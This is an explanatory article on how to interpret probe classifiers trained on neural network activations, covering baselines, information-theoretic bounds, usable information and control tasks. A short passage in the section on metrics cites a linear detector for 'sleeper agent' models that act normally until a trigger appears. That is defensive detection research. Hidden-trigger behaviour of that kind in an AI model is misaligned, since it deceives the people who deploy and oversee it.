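# What High and Low Probe Accuracy Say About a Model's Representations

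## What is a probe, and what is usually concluded from its score?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network to find out whether those activations carry information about some property of the input. The network itself, which may be a language model or an image classifier, stays fixed. When the probe predicts the property well, researchers usually conclude that the network "encodes" the property. When it predicts badly, they usually conclude that the property is either missing or too entangled with other things for the probe to read.

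Researchers use probes because nobody can tell what a model's activations mean by looking at them. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a vector for every token. In BERT, a 2018 language model used in much of the early probing work, each vector holds 768 numbers. Training shaped these numbers to help the model predict text, and no engineer assigned a meaning to any of them. A representation is the vector a model produces for one input at one layer and one position.

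### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a representation carries the tense of a sentence's main verb. The researcher first collects sentences and labels each one "present" or "past", then runs them through the frozen model and saves each sentence's vector at the chosen layer and position. Next, the researcher trains the probe to predict the label from the saved vector. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it changes only the probe's weights. Finally, the researcher scores the probe on held-out sentences, which it did not see in training. *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) reports this experiment on models that turn a whole sentence into one vector, with labels taken from an automatic parser.

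A probe tested on the same verbs it was trained on could do well by learning a list of words ("said" goes with past, "says" with present) without having found anything more general about tense. Conneau and colleagues therefore made sure that no target verb form appeared in more than one of their training, validation and test sets. They used 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing, with equal numbers of present and past.

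The simplest probe is linear. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, write it as

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the representation, $W$ holds one row of weights per class, $b$ holds one constant per class, and the softmax turns the resulting sums into probabilities that add up to one. With two classes, this amounts to drawing a flat boundary through the space of vectors and calling one side "past". For BERT's 768 numbers and two tenses the probe has 1,538 adjustable values. Fitting them is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

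An MLP probe (short for multi-layer perceptron) puts at least one hidden layer in between. In the notation of Bau Lab's *Auxiliary Models for Interpretability*, a course tutorial,

$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. That small change lets the probe pick up patterns no flat boundary can capture. Take a property that holds exactly when one of two coordinates is positive and the other is negative. No weighted sum of the two coordinates separates the cases, but a small MLP can. The price is capacity: with a hidden layer as wide as the input, the BERT tense probe grows from 1,538 adjustable values to about 592,000.

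### Reading the number

Most probing papers report accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the probe gets right. Two other measures are common.

Many probes output a number, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the answer counts as yes. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) needs no cut-off. It is the probability that the probe gives a higher number to a randomly drawn positive example than to a randomly drawn negative one. A probe whose outputs are unrelated to the label gets 0.5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Its AUC was over 99%, so it almost always gave a higher number to a triggered prompt than to an untriggered one.

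For a property that is itself a quantity, such as a date or a temperature, the usual measure is R-squared. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define it for a feature $f$ and its reconstruction $\hat{f}$ as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f-\hat{f})^2]}{\mathrm{Var}[f]}$$

The numerator is the probe's average squared error, and the denominator is the average squared error from always guessing the mean. A probe that predicts every value perfectly scores 1, and one that always guesses the mean scores 0. A bad probe can score below 0 on held-out data.

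Unlike AUC and R-squared, accuracy has no fixed value for a useless probe. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2022) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Answering requires at least the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of a rule that ignores the representation and always predicts the most common class.

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, ran into this with Latin. They probed two sets of word representations, from BERT and from the older fastText, for grammatical attributes such as number and tense. Averaged over the attributes, the Latin probes scored slightly over 65%, which looks respectable. But naming the commonest value every time also scores 65% on average. A second measure, based on how much the representation reduces uncertainty about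 the attribute, came out at roughly zero. The probes had extracted next to nothing, and the accuracy had concealed it. (That second measure is a lower bound, so it does not show that the vectors contain nothing about Latin grammar, only that these probes did not find it.)

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained probes to sort sentences into eight length bands, where the majority-class baseline is 20.1%. Probes on vectors made by averaging a sentence's word vectors reached between 45% and 65% accuracy, depending on the size of the vectors. Against that baseline, 65% is a substantial result, and it surprised the researchers, who had not expected an average to retain length at all.

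A probe should at least beat the majority-class baseline, because a probe that has learned nothing from the vectors won't. But a score well above that baseline can still come from the probe's capacity or from obvious clues in the input.

### Where the customary rules come from

Neuroscientists were training classifiers on recordings of brain activity before researchers applied the method to language models. Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) name that work as the inspiration for *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*. According to Belinkov, the first probing studies in language processing were perhaps those from 2015, in which Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

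Adi and colleagues stated the rule for low scores as an explicit premise in their 2016 paper. They wrote that if we cannot train a classifier to predict a property from a sentence's vector, then the property is not encoded in the vector, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way", given how people are likely to use the vector. This qualification turns a claim about the vector alone into one about the vector and some class of users. A property can fail to be useful to those users even though a different method recovers it completely. The premise covers only failure, but Adi and colleagues went on to treat success as showing that the property is encoded.

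Alain and Bengio brought the method to image classifiers in the same year. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without disturbing it, and suggested that a probe tests whether any information about a given factor is present at that point. Their own results show that a linear probe measures something narrower, which is how well a linear classifier can use that information. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network. Random layers cannot add information about which digit is in the picture, so they had only rearranged the existing information into a form that a linear classifier could use better. Alain and Bengio drew the same conclusion and described their probes as measuring linear separability.

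Two papers from 2018 show how the choice of probe affects what can be concluded from its score. Ettinger and colleagues kept their classifier small because they wanted to test for "straightforward" extractability. If only a complex classifier succeeds, they argued, it may be reconstructing the property from other information, and it becomes doubtful that the vector "captured" it. Conneau and colleagues worried instead that a simple probe would miss properties encoded nonlinearly, so they built training sets large enough for multi-layer probes to find them. They read success generously, as a sign that the model "is storing readable tense information". Both worries are sound, but they conflict, because a simpler probe makes a success more convincing and a failure less so.

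Ettinger and colleagues also applied the rule for low scores. They trained a probe to tell whether a given noun names the doer of a given verb, as "professor" does in "the student was helped by the professor". On vectors from InferSent, a sentence model of the time, the probe scored 50.1%, which is chance. They took this to suggest that InferSent retains as little of this information as averaged word vectors, which cannot retain it because averaging discards word order. The same design of probe scored 97.2% at detecting whether a verb was negated, so it could learn something from InferSent vectors. But the low score comes from one design of probe with 4,000 training examples. It shows that this probe failed to extract the information, but doesn't establish that InferSent had discarded it.

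Belinkov wrote in 2022 that researchers commonly took good probe performance to show that a representation was of high quality, or that the information in it was readable or extractable. They took low performance to show that the property being probed for was "not present" or "not usable". He noted that they often didn't define these terms precisely. *Probing Graph Representations*, a 2023 paper on networks that process graphs, describes the same two inferences as the standard way to interpret a probe.

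These rules are still in use. Barez and colleagues, in their survey of November 2026, write that high accuracy indicates that the information is present, and that low accuracy suggests it is absent "or the probe is not expressive enough". A few pages later, they list the inappropriate uses of probing, and these include inferring from low accuracy that a property is not encoded. The rule for low scores therefore remains mainly as a first guess, which can't be relied on because the probe may not be expressive enough. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has seen test questions in training, drops this guess and treats a negative result as weak evidence of absence that applies only to the linear probe and extraction point tested.

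A high probe error does not prove that a layer lacks the information being probed for, since a probe can fail for other reasons. *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains probing with a translation model whose first layer may or may not carry information about whether the input is English or French. If the layer carried none, the probe's error would stay high, but it is easy to reverse this inference and conclude from a high error that the layer carries none.

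### Four claims behind the word "encoded"

Some of the disagreement over probing is about what "encoded" and "represents" mean. For Barez and colleagues, one proper use of a probe is to establish that a property "is encoded". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are stricter in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, they accept the conclusion that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model "represents refusal here". Both groups would agree on what the probe had measured, but they differ on how much "encoded" or "represents" should imply. The words could refer to at least four different claims.

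The weakest conclusion is that the property is present, meaning that the representation carries some information about it, whether or not any practical probe can read it. Formally, the mutual information between the representation and the property is above zero. A held-out score reliably above the majority-class baseline supports this conclusion, but a low score does not rule it out. Testing it requires a definition of absence that does not depend on any particular probe, and a practical way to tell absence from entanglement.

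A second claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that a stated family of probes predicts it on held-out data better than a stated baseline. Probing experiments measure this directly, and the family is part of the claim. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two rarely active features are encoded in a single number. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both with an R-squared approaching 1, while the best linear decoder reaches only 0.5. Three questions bear on decodability: whether the probe could have achieved a high score by memorising, whether the score reflects the property itself or a correlated one, and, when a probe fails, whether the family was too weak or something else went wrong.

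Someone who says that a model encodes grammar often means more than either of these, namely that the model has worked out something that was not already plain in its input. Decodability alone cannot show this. Adi and colleagues' averaged word vectors, for instance, reached 70% on a word-order task with a 50% baseline, although averaging discards the order. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) makes the point with two reference values: a floor, what a declared baseline already predicts, and a ceiling, what the full input supports. A score is evidence of the model's own contribution only in the range between them. Testing this third claim therefore means asking how much of the score comes from what was already plain in the input.

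The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, meaning that changing it in the representation changes the output in the way expected for that property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes use from representation, which it defines as all the information that could be decoded. Decodability and use don't always coincide. In image models trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes could read the count accurately from final-layer tokens that no longer affected the answer. It also found that swapping certain middle-layer tokens flipped the answer, though probes recovered little about the count from them.

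That second finding is hard to reconcile with a common argument. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) argues that a model can use a property only if it is extractable, based on the theorem that processing cannot create information. The theorem guarantees that a property the model uses is present in the representation, but not that a linear probe, or any other particular family of probes, can decode it. A model may therefore rely on a property even when a probe for it scores low. To find out whether it does, researchers can alter the representation and observe the output.

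## What does it mean for information to be present or absent?

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, gives an exact meaning to the claim that a property is present in a representation.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a property $T$ whose values $t$ occur with probabilities $p(t)$, it is

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

A yes/no property that is "yes" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. If it is "yes" 90% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because a guess of "yes" is usually right. A set of sixteen part-of-speech tags has an entropy of at most 4 bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) reports 3.61 bits for its English text, where some tags are more common than others.

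The conditional entropy $H(T\mid R)$ is the average uncertainty about $T$ that remains once the representation $R$ is known. Mutual information is the reduction:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R)$$

The mutual information between the representation and the property is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent, which is what "absent" means here. It reaches its maximum, the property's entropy $H(T)$, when the representation completely determines the property. A balanced yes/no property has an entropy of 1 bit. If every vector makes one answer 90% likely, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

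The conditional entropy depends on the true probabilities $p(t\mid r)$ and not on any probe. It therefore measures the uncertainty about the label left to an ideal observer who knows how every vector relates to every label and can carry out any computation. Pimentel and colleagues proposed that the goal of probing is to estimate this quantity, then showed that the proposal has an awkward consequence.

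### A representation holds no more than its input

The data-processing inequality states that for any function $f$ of an input $S$,

$$I(T;f(S)) \le I(T;S)$$

Anyone who has $S$ can compute $f(S)$, so $f(S)$ can't contain any information about $T$ that isn't already in $S$. A frozen model's representation is a function of its input, so it contains at most as much information about any property as the input does.

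Pimentel and colleagues added the assumption that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. The ideal observer can then also recover the sentence from the vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. They concluded that, on this definition, looking for syntax in the vectors is "nonsensical" because the answer is known in advance. A year later, two of them called the result "rather unintuitive" and proposed a different measure in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021).

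They argued for the assumption on the grounds that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many points in the vector space, so two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to share a vector. This makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it, because a trained network does not place its vectors at random, and some of its operations, such as ReLU, do map different inputs to the same output.

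### Language models rarely, if ever, merge two prompts

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right and predict the next token, are injective with probability one, meaning that no two different prompts up to a fixed length get the same vector at their last token. The proof assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution and that training takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps.

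The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' last-token vectors as a function of the model's weights. If the model's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, then so is this function. A real-analytic function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. This one is not zero everywhere, because the weights can be set so that an attention head copies the first token at which the prompts differ, which separates their vectors. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same vector. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair collides is also zero. Training also has zero probability of moving the weights onto the collision set, because Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a gradient step cannot shrink a region with volume to one without volume.

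They also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any model or layer they tested. Their algorithm SIPIT rebuilds a prompt one token at a time by trying candidate tokens until the model reproduces the observed vector. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, though it needs the vectors at every position, not just the last.

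The theorem is about real numbers, but computers store rounded ones. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the argument to each layer separately and tested Llama-3 and Qwen models. It found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits. Rounding makes some collisions unavoidable. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token by 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each allow $2^{65{,}536}$ different vectors, fewer than the number of possible 4,000-token prompts with its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, however, so the collision tests are a better guide than this count for text that somebody might write.

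### What is left of "absent"

If the model is injective, the last-token vector $R$ identifies the prompt and therefore any property $T$ that the prompt determines, such as its language, the tense of its first verb, or whether its number of letters is prime. Then $H(T\mid R)=0$ and $I(T;R)=H(T)$, which means that all the information about the property is present in the vector. The same is true of an untrained model, since the theorem already holds at initialisation. Presence in this sense therefore can't show that a model has learned anything.

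Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". They are right about properties that the prompt determines, as far as the idealisation holds. In those cases, missing information is almost never the correct explanation of a low score at the last token.

Information can still be truly absent in other cases. In a decoder-only model, the vector at a given position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so it contains no information about later text beyond what can be predicted from the earlier text. A property that can't be predicted at all from the prompt, such as the result of a coin toss made after it was written, is absent from every layer. Some representations also map different inputs to the same vector by design. Averaging word vectors discards word order, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have the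 same average. If the two sentences are equally common in the data, that average contains no information about who did the chasing.

One recent result seems to contradict this. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders to reconstruct a text from the final-layer vector of its last token. For texts of 512 tokens, the decoders got only 5% to 6% of the tokens right, whether the vectors came from BERT large, a Llama model with a billion parameters or a small Qwen model. A decoder trained on vectors from an untrained transformer got 4.7%. Badger concludes that such vectors contain relatively little information about the input.

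But Badger also accepts that practically all models give different texts different vectors, and so counts a model as invertible only if somebody can find the inverse with limited computing, about 96 hours on one V100 graphics processor. The two results are therefore compatible, since the vector determines the text but a decoder trained with a realistic amount of computing cannot recover it. The arrangement of the information clearly affects how much can be recovered, because the same method recovered 34% of the tokens from a transformer that Badger had trained to reproduce its input, against 5% from one trained to predict the next token.

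### Why a probe's loss has two explanations

Experimenters don't have access to the ideal observer, so they use a probe, which assigns a probability $q(t\mid r)$ to each possible label. Training usually minimises the probe's cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log_2 q(t\mid r)$ over the correct labels. The loss on a single example is 1 bit if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 50%, and 0.15 bits if it gives it 90%.

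Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, split this loss into parts. For a single example,

$$-\log_2 q(t\mid r) = -\log_2 p(t\mid r) + \log_2\frac{p(t\mid r)}{q(t\mid r)}$$

Averaged over the data, the first term on the right becomes $H(T\mid R)$, which equals $H(T)-I(T;R)$. The other becomes the expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they match. So

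$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)]$$

The dataset fixes $H(T)$. The mutual information depends on the representation, and the divergence depends on the probe, but the experimenter observes only their combined effect.

For a balanced yes/no property, $H(T)=1$, and a loss of 1 bit is consistent with any amount of information in the representation, from 0 to 1 bit. The representation could have no information and the probe could be perfect, since $1-0+0=1$, or the representation could have full information and the probe could be useless, since $1-1+1=1$. An intermediate case is 0.4 bits of information with a divergence of 0.4 bits. For example, a probe that outputs "50% yes" for every vector has a loss of 1 bit whether the vectors contain no information about the property or determine it completely. In the first case no observer could do better, while in the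 second the probe fails to use the information available. Its outputs are identical in both cases, so further testing with this probe could not distinguish them.

A low loss is far more informative. Because the divergence cannot be negative,

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - \text{loss}$$

and a loss of 0.3 bits on the same property guarantees at least 0.7 bits of information. (The guarantee concerns the expected loss on new data, so it needs a held-out set large enough to estimate that.) Pimentel and colleagues used this bound to argue for the best-performing probe available, however complex, while others prefer simple probes for fear that a complex one will learn the task by itself.

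Their experiments show how much the divergence can distort a comparison. They probed multilingual BERT and fastText for parts of speech in eleven languages. FastText gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so under their assumption that BERT's vector identifies the word, BERT's vector must hold at least as much information about the tag. Yet in Turkish the loss was 0.36 bits for BERT and 0.23 bits for fastText, and BERT did no better than fastText in six of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fitting the probe with limited training data. If so, the Turkish probe failed to extract at least 0.13 bits that BERT's vectors contained, and ranking the two representations by loss would have put them in the wrong order.

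### How much information an accuracy guarantees

Most papers report accuracy instead of loss. Fano's inequality, from the early 1950s, converts accuracy into a guaranteed amount of information. For a property with $M$ equally common values and a probe with error rate $\varepsilon$,

$$I(T;R) \ge \log_2 M - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon\log_2(M-1)$$

where $h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of whether the probe is wrong. Suppose someone sees only the probe's guess. To find the true value, they still have to learn whether the guess is wrong, which takes at most $h(\varepsilon)$ bits on average. If it is, they must also learn which of the other $M-1$ values is correct. The rest of the original $\log_2 M$ bits must have come from the representation.

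With two values the last term vanishes, leaving $1-h(\varepsilon)$:

| Accuracy on a balanced yes/no property | Information guaranteed, out of 1 bit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.92 |

The guaranteed amount of information falls much faster than accuracy. A probe at 60% accuracy is reliably better than chance if the test set is large enough, so the property is present, but the guaranteed amount is about an eighteenth of what it is at 90%.

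The same probe accuracy guarantees more information when there are more possible values. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assigned values to named keys and then asked for one of the values. When the model answered incorrectly, a linear probe on its final layer picked the right value out of about 50 candidates 74% of the time. If the candidates were equally common on those trials, Fano's inequality implies that the layer contained at least about 3.3 of the possible 5.6 bits of information about the right value.

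Karim and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that for each error rate up to chance level there is a case with exactly the guaranteed amount of information. But a lower bound near zero permits any amount of information above it, so the inequality does not support their interpretation that high error implies low information. For example, a classifier that is always wrong about a balanced yes/no property carries one full bit of information about it, since reversing its answers makes it perfect.

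A probe's accuracy, however low, doesn't set an upper limit on the information present. Even the raw outputs of a classifier with 50% accuracy can fully determine the property. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example with a balanced label that is 0 or 1. The score for class 0 is always 0, while the score for class 1 is −2 when the label is 0 and −1 when it is 1. Class 0 always has the higher score, so the classifier always picks it and is right half the time, even though the label can be read from the score for class 1. The example uses a language model's output scores, but the arithmetic is the same for a probe. A probe with these scores would have an accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 1, because AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off.

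### Usable information

Under mutual information, nearly everything counts as present, because the measure assumes an ideal observer with unlimited computation. Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, uses an example that goes back to Scott Aaronson to show why this clashes with the ordinary idea of knowing something. Take a number $k$ for which $2^k-1$ is prime. Then "$2^k-1$" describes one prime, and "the next prime after $2^k-1$" describes another. Each description picks out exactly one number, so neither leaves any uncertainty in Shannon's sense. But writing out the digits is easy from the first description, while the second requires a search, and nobody knows an algorithm guaranteed to finish it in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of $k$). Hewitt feels that he knows the first prime but not the second, because he would still have to find the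 second.

Hewitt also imagines a box that receives hard logic puzzles and returns a unique but arbitrary serial number for each. The serial number determines the puzzle and therefore its solution, so the mutual information is complete. But the box has not made any puzzle easier to solve, and Hewitt denies that it knows anything about the solutions. The theorem does not rule out that an injective model is such a box.

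Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal observer with one who may use only a stated set of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$. For probing, $\mathcal{V}$ is the probe family. Its lowest achievable loss with the representation is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid R) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\,[-\log_2 f[R](T)]$$

where $f[R](T)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the correct label. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest loss without the representation. Usable information, also called $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the difference:

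$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid R)$$

Xu and colleagues require that the predictors can ignore the representation, which a linear probe can do by setting its weights to zero. Usable information is therefore never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains linear regressions with a fixed Gaussian error, it is proportional to R-squared multiplied by the variance of the property. For ordinary probe families, it is a lower bound on mutual information, as *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* notes, so any usable information a probe finds is also present in Shannon's sense.

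Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted coded message about an enemy's plans. The coded text determines the plain text, so both have the same mutual information with the plans. But a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing about the plans from the coded text and a great deal from the plain text.

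A network layer can do the same for the earlier example of a property that holds when two numbers have opposite signs. Let the numbers, $a$ and $b$, each be $+1$ or $-1$, independently and with equal probability. The best a linear probe can do is answer "50% yes" every time, so the usable information is 0 bits. Suppose the next layer computes $|a-b|$, which takes only two ReLU units. The result is 2 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't, so a linear probe can read it perfectly and the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information with the property is 1 bit both before and after this step. The layer also discards some information, because $|a-b|$ doesn't reveal which number was positive. As *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it, such a step "can only make existing information more usable".

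This explains why probe scores often rise with depth, even though *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) describes information about the input as dissipating through a network's successive layers. Linear probes for places and dates improve over the early layers and level off around the middle of the network, according to work by Gurnee and Tegmark cited in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores for sentiment peak in the middle layers and then decline. A network can rearrange information in ways that make it easier for a linear probe to read and, in later layers, harder.

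Part of the rise can also come from attention, which can increase the mutual information at a single position by bringing in information from other tokens. The data-processing inequality allows this because it applies to a whole layer, not to each position. At the last token, though, von Strauss found no collisions at any layer in the models tested at full precision. If a probe's score there keeps rising with depth, the information already present has become more usable, and no new information about the prompt has arrived.

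Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for vectors with many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that for probe families of limited complexity, the estimation error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

### Does "encoded" then depend on who is looking?

The drawback of this definition is that the answer depends on the observer. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information an "observer-relative" version of Shannon's. If a researcher switches from linear probes to MLP probes, the amount of usable information in a model can rise even though the model has not changed. That seems wrong if "encoded" is supposed to describe the model.

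In 2011, the psychologists Gallistel and King made a similar complaint about measuring information by an observer's beliefs, calling the subjectivity this implies "deeply unsettling". Pimentel and Cotterell quote them and show how such a measure can go wrong. If two fair coins are tossed independently and an observer believes with two-thirds confidence that they will match, then by the observer's beliefs, seeing one coin provides about 0.08 bits of information about the other. It actually provides none, and acting on the belief makes the observer's predictions worse.

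Usable information avoids this problem because it averages over what actually happens rather than what the observer expects. Here it would be zero. The amount of usable information depends on the probe family, much as a substance's solubility depends on the solvent. But once the probe family is fixed, the amount is a fact about the representation and the data that anyone can check.

We still have to choose which family of functions to allow. Hewitt offers two replies to the worry that a better extraction method would make a network "know" more than before. The first accepts this, because what a network knows depends on who is trying to extract it. The second is that the better method existed all along, so any probe gives only a lower bound on what the network knows. The second reply sounds more objective, but it still has to exclude some methods. If every function is allowed, usable information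 becomes mutual information again, and the box of serial numbers would count as knowing the solutions.

One could instead allow only methods that run in a feasible amount of time. This restriction matters for pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short secret seed into a long string. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, a strong generator's output is indistinguishable from true randomness to any polynomial-time observer without the seed. But the restriction is still too loose for most probing, because a feasible method could recover the prompt and rerun the entire language model on it.

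A claim of decodability therefore has to name the probe family, because whether "layer 8 encodes tense" is true depends on which family is used. Lee and colleagues take a similar view of claims that models represent things linearly. They consider such claims well defined only relative to a model, a location within it, a definition of the feature and a dataset.

The choice of observer need not be arbitrary, because the model's own readout can serve as one. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares a trained linear probe with the model's unembedding, the matrix that turns its final vectors into scores for the next token. If the probe recovers more than the unembedding does, it has found information that the model's output does not yet fully express. However, applying the unembedding to a middle layer skips the computation that the remaining layers would have done.

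Usable information assumes the best probe in the family, but a real probe has to be found from limited data. Pimentel and Cotterell therefore measure how much information an observer can extract after seeing a given number of labelled examples. BERT's vectors are so large that, with very few examples, probes trained on them did worse than a simple distribution over the labels that ignored the vectors. With more data the extracted information grew, and in theory it approaches the usable information of the family. The same representation and probe family can therefore give a negative result with a hundred examples and a positive one with a hundred thousand.

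## Could the probe have produced a high score by itself?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score can arise in two ways. The model's representations may already separate the labelled groups, so that the probe only has to find the boundary. Or the probe may learn the task from the labels, using the representations only to tell inputs apart.

### A linear probe can fit random labels

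Suppose a researcher saves 2,000 vectors from a model with 4,096 numbers per vector and labels each one $+1$ or $-1$. A linear probe fits every label exactly if there are weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$w\cdot h_i + b = y_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,2000$$

where $h_i$ is the $i$-th vector and $y_i$ its label. These are 2,000 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns. If the vectors are in general position, which here means that none of them lies in the flat subspace through the others, the equations are independent and have a solution for any choice of labels. The researcher could replace the labels with coin tosses and still find a hyperplane that splits the training set perfectly. Training accuracy of 100% therefore says nothing about the representation.

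More data removes this freedom only gradually. A hyperplane in 4,096 dimensions can still produce exactly half of all possible labellings of 8,194 points, according to a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965.

Held-out data exposes this kind of fitting when each example has its own random label, because the training labels can't be used to predict the new ones and accuracy falls to chance. It works less well when the same items recur, which is why Conneau and colleagues kept any verb form from appearing in both training and test data. In part-of-speech tagging, each example is one word in a sentence, and most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the vector for "walk" to the tag "verb". A probe that has learned only this mapping will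 usually be right about "walk" in a held-out sentence too.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how well a probe can score by memorising words alone. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn according to the real tags' frequencies, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word in the training and test data. If "walk" drew "adjective", it was labelled an adjective everywhere. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict these tags. No model could have learned the random tags from text, so the probe had to learn them word by word. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

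Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, with 45 tags and about 40,000 training sentences:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

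The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags. But the large MLP learned a random tag for each word almost as well as it learned the real tags, so much of its 97.3% accuracy could come from memorising. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so linearity alone doesn't prevent memorising.

They built a similar control for predicting which word each word depends on grammatically. They randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. An MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. Dropout, then the usual way to constrain a probe, did little to improve the selectivity of MLPs. Shrinking the hidden layer or penalising large weights worked better.

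Two layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes there rely on it more.

High selectivity does not by itself show that the model learned the property from context. Barez and colleagues say it indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property, which is too strong if it means this. When Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained network over ELMo's word vectors, a linear probe on the network's output still had a selectivity of 20.6. Real tags are easier to learn than random ones partly because similar words tend to share a tag, and word vectors already reflect that similarity.

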